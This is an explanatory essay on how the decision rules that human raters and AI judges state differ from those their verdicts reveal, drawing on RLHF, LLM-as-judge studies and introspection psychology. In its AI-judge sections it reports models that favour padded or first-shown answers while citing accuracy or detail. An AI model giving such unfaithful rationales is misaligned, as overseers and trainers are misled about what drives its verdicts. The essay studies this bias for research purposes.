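# Stated and revealed decision rules in human raters and AI judges

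## What an evaluator's decision rule is and two ways to find it

An evaluator is a person or an AI model that scores or compares things. Teachers who mark essays and managers who rank job candidates are evaluators, and so is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) when it is asked which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers often call human evaluators raters and AI evaluators judges. An evaluator's decision rule is the way it turns what it sees into a verdict, including how much each consideration counts. Researchers can infer the rule from many verdicts or ask the evaluator how it decides, but the two methods do not always give the same result.

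Suppose a rater reads two answers to a medical question, picks the longer one and says it was "more accurate". Length is a cue, an observable feature that may affect a verdict. Accuracy, as she perceives it, is an attribute, a quality she infers from several cues, perhaps the length, the figures in the text and the confident tone. Her stated rule consists of the criteria she reports, here accuracy. If an evaluator has instructions, its stated rule also includes the criteria it received and says it applied. Her revealed rule is the one her verdicts imply. If she compares two hundred more pairs and usually picks the longer answer, even when both contain the same facts, length has a large weight in her revealed rule. A weight is a number for how strongly a cue or attribute affects the verdict when the others stay fixed. She may sincerely believe she chose for accuracy and not have noticed the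 effect of length.

### How verdicts train and test AI models

Human ratings shape AI models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use people's preferences as a proxy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The textbook divides the work into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' requests. They collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

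e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so a lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance. One number per answer has to carry everything that moved the rater. *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface she used. The formula has no place for her reasons. If she chose the longer answer and called it more accurate, the reward model learns from the choice alone.

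Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the rater instead. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists evaluating models, training them and building datasets among the uses of these judges. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), described three formats: the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. The study's default prompt for comparisons tells the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the length and order of the answers, and to write a short explanation before its verdict. Verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched those of human raters more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human raters matched one another.

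Even with agreement at that level, the opening case could still recur in an AI judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added to each a reworded copy of its own list, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude each preferred the padded version in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4. In one example, about how genetic information passes from DNA to proteins, GPT-3.5's stated reason was that the padded answer was "more detailed and accurate".

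In training, a judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … , where each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Such a rubric makes the stated rule explicit, including the weights, but it doesn't establish what influences the judge's score on each criterion, which can still depend on the answer's length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question under the same AI judge, controlling for the answer's position and the model that wrote it. Each doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. In six-turn conversations from a second dataset, the improvement in rank was three places.

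Evaluators explain their verdicts in two main forms. A rationale comes with the verdict or after it, while a chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Some judges produce neither. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested one that just names the answer it prefers, and another that answers the question itself, analyses both candidates and then decides. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text so far, so only reasoning written before the verdict can influence it. Zheng and colleagues saw such an influence when they tested GPT-4 as a judge of mathematics answers. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, but in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first. A chain of thought can still be incomplete, or argue for a conclusion that the model reached by other means.

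### Used, stated, both or neither

Whether a cue affects the verdict and whether the evaluator names it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The evaluator names the cue | The evaluator does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **The cue moves the verdict** | Used and stated: the rater says she likes longer answers, and her choices bear this out | Used but unstated: length moves her choices, and she mentions only accuracy |
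| **The cue does not move the verdict** | Stated but unused: she says that citations decided it, yet she would have chosen the same answer without them | Neither: the typeface makes no difference, and she does not bring it up |

Both mismatches can appear in a single explanation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a puzzle by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to take hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most of them then solved the puzzle within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging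 cord had played any part.

A cue that evaluators use but don't state causes trouble because nobody knows to look for it. Someone could read a thousand rationales about accuracy and find no mention of length, while the training process still picks up whatever the verdicts reward. In a public set of human preferences, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and that length alone could not tell them apart. Yet RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight skew, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

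A cue that a judge states but does not use gives false assurance. If a judge reports that it checked each answer for dangerous advice, a hospital may assume that dangerous answers lose marks and skip its own check. A developer who works on a criterion that the judge states but does not apply will see no change in the scores. A stated but unused cue is easier to catch than a cue the judge uses but does not state, because a researcher can find the first in the judge's report but has to think of the second before testing it.

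The table's categories are less distinct in practice. A rater may use accuracy and name it but misstate its weight, saying that it accounts for 80 per cent of her verdict when it accounts for 30.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade its reader and still be wrong about how the verdict was reached. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave AI researchers the standard terms for this. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's decision. An explanation can have either without the other. In some systems, for example, a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a human judge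 in court who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because people will trust it when they shouldn't.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model reasoned, so their approval measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The system explains its output by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect what the model did.

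In the 2023 study, GPT-4 acted as a judge and compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, seeing them in both orders. It preferred whichever answer came first, and each time it wrote that this answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. Each rationale is plausible by itself, so only a reader who sees both can tell that position affected the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find some input where the two don't match. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that any check on an explanation must be one the explanation could fail. Some methods fail such checks badly,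 producing the same explanation even after researchers scramble the model's internal parameters.

"Faithfulness" also has a second meaning. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) applies the word to chains of thought in which every step follows logically and no essential step is missing. A chain could meet both conditions and still be wrong about what led to the verdict, so results for the two meanings are not interchangeable.

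### Why neither route gives the rule directly

Researchers usually infer a rule from verdicts by fitting an equation to them, as in policy capturing, which estimates an evaluator's weights by regression. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) wrote the simplest version as a weighted sum, J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … , where J is the judgment, each X is a piece of information and each A is its weight. He warned that even an equation that predicted every judgment would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process. For example, if a clinician's judgments fit the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY), they fit X + Y exactly as well, because the two expressions are always equal for positive values. A researcher couldn't tell from the judgments whether the clinician squares, multiplies and takes a root or just adds. Hoffman compared this to describing minerals by their chemical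 formulas. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the formula is correct for each but incomplete.

A more common difficulty is that cues occur together. In the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, so preferring length would have led to nearly the same choices as preferring quality. *JudgmentBench* then brought back 12 raters for 300 comparisons in which the text from the lower-quality group was the longer one. Even this could not isolate the effect of length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis, and for the same reason a large weight on length is not necessarily a bias.

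Asking evaluators for their rule has a different problem, which is that they may describe their perceptions correctly without identifying the cues that produced them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this point, noting that readers infer qualities such as informativeness from cues rather than observing them directly. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. When the answer people chose was longer than its rivals, they tended to perceive it as more factual and informative. The association was small, at 0.09 on a standardised scale, but it was only 0.01 for a count of numbers and capitalised words, which was designed to measure factual content. People's reasons for their choices were much more closely associated with the qualities they perceived than with any measured feature of the text, though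 this may be partly because they rated their perceptions and reasons together after the conversation had ended. Still, the rater in the opening case may be accurately describing how the longer answer struck her, but her account leaves out how its length contributed to that impression.

### Three questions to put to every study

No study observes an evaluator's decision rule directly. Researchers instead use regression weights, the effect of changing one cue, or a preference they deliberately trained into a model, and each substitute has its own weaknesses. Agreement with other evaluators is a poor substitute. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), researchers choosing an AI judge to supply training rewards compared five candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger models and took the one with the highest average correlation, 0.714. This is a sensible way to find a judge whose verdicts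 resemble those of the stronger models, but it doesn't show that the judge reaches its verdicts in the same way.

What evaluators say about their decision rules can depend on what researchers ask them and when. PRISM's participants said which qualities mattered to them in general before they saw any answers, and later said why they had chosen a particular answer. The first task is to summarize one's values and the second is to explain a single choice, and a person could do one well and the other badly. With AI judges, timing also matters because an explanation can affect the verdict only if the judge produces it first.

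**Could an outsider have given the same report?** Nisbett and Wilson had students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages, and rate its emotional impact. The passages made no detectable difference to the ratings. Yet most students who had read them said they increased the impact, and students who had read the scene without them predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups seem to have drawn on a common idea of what makes writing moving. This kind of comparison is an observer control, and it matters just as much when reports are correct. If someone who sees only the two answers and the verdict can guess the evaluator's reasons equally well, the evaluator's account may be true, but it gives the overseer no more information than that guess would.

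## Experiments that change one thing and ask people why they chose

Researchers can check what people say about their choices by changing a single cue and deciding at random who sees which version. If the groups' average judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the cue made the difference. The researchers also ask people what influenced them and compare the answers with the effect they measured. They don't need to know the rest of anyone's decision rule. Researchers now test AI judges in a similar way, by swapping the labels on two answers and reading the judge's explanation.

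Nisbett and Wilson built much of their case against self-reports on small experiments of this kind, mostly about everyday judgments. Participants typically denied being influenced by cues that had a clear effect and said they were influenced by cues that had no detectable effect.

### Cues that worked and cues that didn't

Nisbett and Wilson began the stocking study after noticing by accident that people favoured whichever item of clothing was on the right. They had been trying, without success, to vary the smell of clothes on display. In one version of the study, 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Interviewers presented the exercise as a consumer survey and asked which article was the best quality, and then why. People chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nakajima, Kurokawa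 and Masutani report the full split in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur between one and two times in a hundred.

Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or were "dealing with a madman".

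In another study, participants mistook the effects of disliking someone for the causes. They watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive and most of those who saw the cold one found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular qualities. The participants denied this effect, and those who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater who scores an answer on several criteria could make the same mistake. She might dislike the answer as a whole, mark it down for style and clarity,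 and then cite those marks as her reasons for disliking it.

In a third experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. The word pairs doubled the rate of the intended answers, such as the brand name Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the pairs as a reason, and forgetting doesn't explain this, because nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

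People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Students read the harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with or without certain descriptive passages. Average ratings of its impact with and without each passage differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86 per cent of the students who read one of the passages, a description of a baby's messy crib, said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the hall while some students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students watched with the projector out of focus, which also made no difference, and most of them correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson considered people's reports reasonably accurate only in this last case.

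### Shared beliefs about causes

Nisbett and Wilson thought the wrong answers arose because people explain a choice by judging how plausible it is that a certain kind of cue would produce that kind of response, rather than by recalling how they made the choice. Sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but position on a table is not. Beliefs about what is plausible may come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), unstated assumptions that people pick up from their culture, or noticing what tends to go together. When none of these helps, people may look for a cause that resembles the effect.

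Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not there. The check uses private knowledge. People know their own histories, feelings and plans, and what they were paying attention to, far better than observers do. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that this knowledge makes people feel they can also observe how they form their judgments.

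The theory implies that people will often be right about their reasons. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will dislike him and know why. Reports should be accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind, looks like a cause, and has few plausible alternatives. They should be inaccurate about what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the order of the options or the contrast with the previous one. The theory also implies that outsiders who share the same beliefs will be right and wrong in the same places. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found something similar in their work on emergencies. People were less likely to help when others were present, but insisted that the others had not influenced them. Outsiders who were told about the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

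Nisbett tested both implications with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in whether they described her as attractive, listed superb academic credentials, said she spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or mentioned a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had influenced them. Observers saw no file and only answered questions such as how much a person's good looks would affect their liking for her. The table shows how closely the women's average reports matched the observers' answers and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no match.

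| Judgment | Women's reports and observers' answers | Women's reports and measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she is | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were accurate only about intelligence, where their culture has clear ideas about what should count, and the observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the answer of an observer given a general description of the situation. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each compares averages across only five factors, so one or two unusual factors could change it greatly, and averages don't show whether any individual woman knew what had influenced her.

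### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the cues they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did, so psychologists seem to have no better sense of these influences than their participants. They also conceded that an effective cue may have been only one of several causes, so someone who named another reason could have been right about what mattered most. They added that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the people who heard the saw may have sensed that the experimenter expected them to blame it.

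Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concentrated on demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment about the answer the experimenter wants. One way to detect them is to describe the experiment to outsiders and ask what result they expect. Nisbett and Wilson's observer comparison is almost the same procedure. When participants and observers agree, they may share a belief about causes, or they may have made the same guess about what the experimenter wanted. Adair and Spinner also found Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective.

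Smith and Miller had already objected in 1978, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, that no finding could refute the argument. A wrong report counts as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, while a correct one can count as a lucky use of a shared belief. The observer standard partly answers this, since a participant who reported more accurately than the observers would be evidence against the theory. It is harder to answer their objection that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that participants could not observe. In most of these experiments, the cause is a difference between two groups, and each person sees only one version. Smith and Miller also criticised some of the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that participants did have such access. They thought researchers should study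 when people have it rather than whether they have it at all.

Smith and Miller raised a difficulty with the stocking study, which Newell and Shanks developed in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). The shoppers looked along the row from left to right, as people usually do. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches to the newer pair if it seems no worse. If the stockings are identical, she will end up with the last pair. Her reason is quality, as she says, and position matters only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be strange to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the woman's choice.

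This may be what happened, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way. If everyone had followed the rule and seen no differences, all 52 would have chosen the last pair, but only about 21 did. Even if the explanation is right, the shoppers' answers did not explain why one pair outsold the others, because they left out the order. The answers could accurately describe what the shoppers were trying to do and still be useless for predicting what would happen if someone rearranged the table.

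Newell and Shanks list four criteria for a fair test of awareness. Relevance requires researchers to ask about the information that people used in deciding, and they think the question about the stockings' position fails this test. Immediacy means asking during the decision, if this does not disturb it, or as soon afterwards as possible. Sensitivity means giving people good conditions for retrieving what they know, such as by showing them the same cues again. Reliability means that answers should not depend on things that had no effect on the choice, such as a wish to look sensible. The shop interviews did well on immediacy because the interviewers asked at once, but people who fear looking foolish give less reliable answers. Newell and Shanks also cite experiments from the 1980s in which participants' reports predicted their responses better than observers' guesses did. They conclude that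 Nisbett and Wilson were far too strong in claiming that participants have no advantage over observers.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the stocking case, argues that sceptics expect the wrong thing of introspection. It is meant to make people aware of a mental process, such as weighing up two pairs and settling on one, but not of what caused the process to go as it did. The paper argues that sceptics also confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a past event, so a shopper's mistaken answer to "why?" may be a failure of those abilities instead. This may defend introspection, but it does not make rationales more useful, because a rationale usually answers a "why" question about a verdict and its reader wants to know the causes.

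### Reports made while people think

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out their view of which verbal reports are reliable in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and expanded it in a book four years later. According to Hurlburt's summary of the book in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (1990), two kinds of report come closest to the actual thinking. In the first, people think aloud as they work, which Ericsson and Simon believed leaves the thinking unchanged. In the second, people say everything they can remember about their thoughts immediately after finishing, while much of the material is still in short-term memory.

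Under this scheme, the shoppers answered soon enough, but the researchers asked them for a cause instead of a record of their thoughts. A rater who thought aloud might say that one answer was long, gave a dosage and sounded confident. A researcher could then see whether she had noticed the length, which a later verdict of "more accurate" would conceal. But even a perfect record would leave out influences that never became thoughts, possibly including position.

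Hurlburt thinks both sides claimed too much. Nisbett and Wilson drew a conclusion about mental processes in general from a few kinds of experiment. They also admitted that their evidence did not cover more careful methods, such as interrupting people in the middle of a process or coaching them in how to observe it. Hurlburt used such a method. He trained people to describe whatever they were experiencing when a beep sounded, and some needed as long as half an hour to describe one second. They often reported experiencing several things at once, such as an image together with words, and Hurlburt doubts that a single stream of speech can capture that. He deliberately did not ask why they were having the experience. This probably makes the reports more trustworthy, but they then lack the explanation that someone checking a verdict most wants.

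### Attempts to repeat the position effect

Repetitions of the famous stocking study have only partly reproduced its preference for the rightmost item. Nakajima and his colleagues mention two. In one, which used athletic socks, the effect appeared only when passers-by were under time pressure. The other, *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006), found the bias in only one spatial arrangement. People often prefer the middle. In Californian supermarkets that stocked identical products in three rows, shoppers took 52 per cent from the middle row. When researchers pinned five identical pairs of white socks in a vertical line, people again favoured the middle pair, according to the magazine The Psychologist.

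Nakajima and colleagues found a bias to the right in two Japanese field studies. In a university cafeteria with three bins of chopsticks, they estimated that customers took an average of 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle one and 129 from the right one. The effect was much smaller in supermarkets, where customers took 21 per cent of items from the leftmost of four rows of the same product and 29 per cent from the rightmost. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms so that people reached for goods with the other. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost. Much of an apparent preference for a position in a real shop may therefore come from which hand people use.

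Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, offers a way to sort the conflicting results. When people can take in all the options at a glance, as with identical boxes on a shelf, the middle one gets more attention and is easier to reach. When they have to go through the options one by one, an option can gain from being seen first or last. Dayan (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, showed this with menus in a laboratory and a café, where dishes and drinks were about 20 per cent more popular at either end of their category than in the middle. Bar-Hillel's distinction also fits the stocking shoppers, who went through the options one by one, but it does not explain why only the last pair gained.

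The shoppers may still have been wrong to deny an effect in 1977, but one sample of 52 people is weak evidence of how strongly position affects choices elsewhere. Kuehberger and colleagues also found that people could predict the position bias correctly once they had enough detail to imagine the situation. This bears on the theory of shared beliefs because it suggests that people can sometimes discover an influence by imagining themselves in the chooser's place, even when the influence sounds absurd as a general rule.

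### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the faces, so that people received the one they had turned down. Many failed to notice and went on to explain why they had preferred it. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. In a follow-up article, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to carry forward Nisbett and Wilson's work, which no experimental programme was doing even though their article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research.

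The researchers varied how long people could look at the faces and how similar the two faces were. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Pitfalls to Problem Solving* reports that people with unlimited time still detected only about a quarter of the switches, and that most missed them even when the faces looked very different. The Psychologist reported that people's explanations of switched choices matched their explanations of real ones in emotional engagement, detail and confidence.

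The objection about position does not apply here. A feature that only the second face has cannot have made a person choose the first. Some explanations may still have been true by luck, for example if a person cited a friendly smile and both faces had one. The results also leave open whether people invent reasons when nobody switches the faces. But they show that a listener cannot tell invented reasons from real ones by how sincere, detailed or confident they sound. In the terms that Jacovi and Goldberg introduced for AI explanations, the two kinds are about equally plausible, though only the real ones can be faithful.

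Later critics have asked whether people miss the switch or just keep quiet about it. Johansson told The Psychologist that interviews after the experiment had ruled out mere politeness. However, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which hints that the experimenter was unreliable made participants more likely to report a mismatch. Some people who would normally say nothing must therefore have either noticed the switch or been ready to notice it once they had reason to be suspicious.

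*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported the switch, and that small details of the experimental design strongly affected how often they reported one. The paper concludes that people detect the switch but hesitate to say so. The claim about hesitation is less secure, because pupils widen involuntarily and their widening shows only that people reacted to the mismatch, not that they knew about it.

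*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), by contrast, found no sign on a computer task that social pressure was responsible. The paper argues that autistic adults are less susceptible to social pressure from an experimenter, so they should report more switches if politeness explains the effect. But with 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The original detection rates are best read as the share of switches people were willing to report, and they probably noticed more. Politeness explains silence about a switch better than it explains a detailed, confident account of why the wrong face was more attractive.

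### Group averages and individual knowledge

Experiments that randomly vary a cue measure its effect on a group, which limits what they can show about any one person's report. If position had made no difference to the stocking shoppers, about 13 would have chosen each pair, or about 26 for the two pairs on the right. Those two pairs attracted 11 more people than that. Position may therefore have changed as few as 11 shoppers' choices, and nobody can tell which 11. The other 41 may have been right to deny its influence, although any who believed the stockings differed in quality were wrong.

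Nisbett and Wilson had this problem in their word-pair study. They estimated how many students each pair had influenced by taking the number who gave the answer and subtracting the number who would have given it anyway. They then compared this estimate with the number who reported an influence when asked directly. For some answers, no students reported an influence. For another, the number who did was 244 per cent of the estimate. These comparisons show that some students were wrong about what had influenced them, but not which students.

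An average effect of zero can hide real effects on individual readers. Among the students who said the physical description of the baby in Updike's scene had affected them, most thought it increased the emotional impact, but a sizeable minority thought it reduced the impact. If the description strengthened the impact for some readers and weakened it for others, the group average would hardly change, even though those readers had reported correctly.

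The choice of cues matters as much as the averages. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so a shopper who normally buys the sheerest pair could not use that criterion. The experiment removed her main reasons for choosing and then asked her about an influence that hardly anyone would suspect. When the job file included something that most people treat as a reason, such as academic credentials in a judgment of intelligence, the women's reports closely matched the measured effects.

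These experiments are good evidence that people overlook influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order of the options or a general liking for someone. They are much weaker evidence against a teacher's claim that she marks essays mainly on the quality of the argument. To check that claim, researchers would need many of her marks on essays that differ in argument, style, length and everything else she might care about. They could then estimate how much weight she gives each quality and compare that with what she reports, as a 2025 study did with choices among options with several attributes.

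## Comparing the weights people report with the weights in their judgments

Policy capturing estimates how much weight people's judgments give to each of several cues, and researchers can compare those weights with the ones people report. The findings are more mixed than Nisbett and Wilson's. Doctors' stated weights have predicted their judgments poorly, while people choosing between rental homes have reported their weights quite accurately. Some of the difference comes from the tasks and some from how researchers calculate and compare the weights.

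### From many judgments to a set of weights

Much of this research starts from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgment. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, explain it using the example of arthritis. A doctor can't directly see how active a patient's disease is, so she combines cues such as pain, morning stiffness and laboratory results into a judgment. Each cue is an uncertain sign of the disease. One side of the lens links the disease to the cues, and the other links the cues to her judgment.

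Policy capturing needs only the doctor's judgments and the information the doctor had, so it can describe how people judge even when nobody can check whether they are right. Dhami's (2001) thesis on English magistrates, *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, gives the example of a defendant whom a magistrate keeps in custody for fear that he will offend. Nobody can find out whether he would have offended if released.

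Researchers first list cues drawn from interviews, professional guidelines or the law. They then write cases, such as invented patients or job offers, that combine the cues in different ways, and each person judges every case. Eleven yes-or-no cues have 2,048 possible combinations, but Paul Slovic used only 128 of them in his 1969 study of stockbrokers. To do so, he had to assume that combinations of three or more cues had no effect of their own, as John and Edwards (1978) explain in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*. Researchers may also repeat a few cases to see whether people judge them the same way twice, and set others aside to test the equation fitted to the rest.

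Researchers then run a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the judgments. They run it separately for each person, because an average of raters who care only about accuracy and raters who care only about length would describe neither group.

For each cue, the regression produces a coefficient, β, which shows how far the judgment moves when that cue changes by a standard amount and the others stay the same. It also produces R², the share of the variation in the judgments that the weighted sum accounts for. Hoffman combined these into relative weights:

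relative weight = β × r / R²,

where r is the cue's simple correlation with the judgments. The relative weights add up to 1, so they can serve as percentages. To get stated weights in the same form, Hoffman asked people to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance.

### A worked example

Suppose a rater scores 200 chatbot answers for quality. A fact-checker has already scored their accuracy, a program has counted their words, and another person has scored how friendly their tone is. The researchers chose the answers so that these three cues are uncorrelated, so longer answers, for example, are on average no more accurate or friendly than shorter ones. The rater's scores correlate 0.3 with accuracy, 0.6 with length and 0.1 with tone.

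When cues are uncorrelated, β equals r, so each cue contributes r² to R². The total is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.46, and dividing each contribution by 0.46 gives the relative weights. The researchers then ask the rater to divide 100 points among the three cues.

| Cue | Correlation with her scores | Correlation squared | Relative weight | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 0.09 | 20% | 60% |
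| Length | 0.6 | 0.36 | 78% | 10% |
| Tone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% | 30% |

She gives the fewest points to length, which has the most weight in her scores. The weighted sum leaves 54 per cent of the variation unexplained. She may score inconsistently, respond to a cue that nobody measured, or follow a rule that a weighted sum can't express.

Researchers can also test her report by using her points as the weights in an equation that predicts her scores. Her points account for only 16 per cent of the variation in her scores, compared with 46 per cent for the fitted weights. Weighting the three cues equally would account for 33 per cent, so an overseer who relied on her explanation would predict her scores less accurately than one who had no explanation and weighted the cues equally.

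The choice of index also affects the result. Length's coefficient is twice that of accuracy, but its relative weight is four times as large, because relative weights square the correlations when the cues are uncorrelated. If the rater had reported 30, 60 and 10, in proportion to the coefficients, she would still seem to have underrated her main cue when compared with 20, 78 and 2. According to John and Edwards, the reported weights of the two brokers in Slovic's study of stockbrokers closely matched the size of each cue's effect, but an index based on squares made the fitted weights look more extreme. When a study finds that people spread their points too evenly, part of the error may come from the index.

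Hoffman warned that a model can fit someone's judgments well without showing how they reached them. His example was a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist said that some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme and that others mattered only in pairs. A model built from this description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, but a plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated 0.91. The psychologist had also overestimated the importance of the pairs, and Hoffman suggested that people may like to think their judgments are more complex than they are. However, this was only one person, and he may have looked for patterns as he said, since weighted sums can closely imitate more complicated rules.

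### When cues go together

In most real collections of answers, the cues are correlated. Suppose that longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two cues, and that the rater's scores still correlate 0.3 with accuracy and 0.6 with length. Leaving tone aside, the coefficient for accuracy is now

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.

Accuracy loses all its weight, because its correlation with her scores is exactly what one would expect if she looked only at length.

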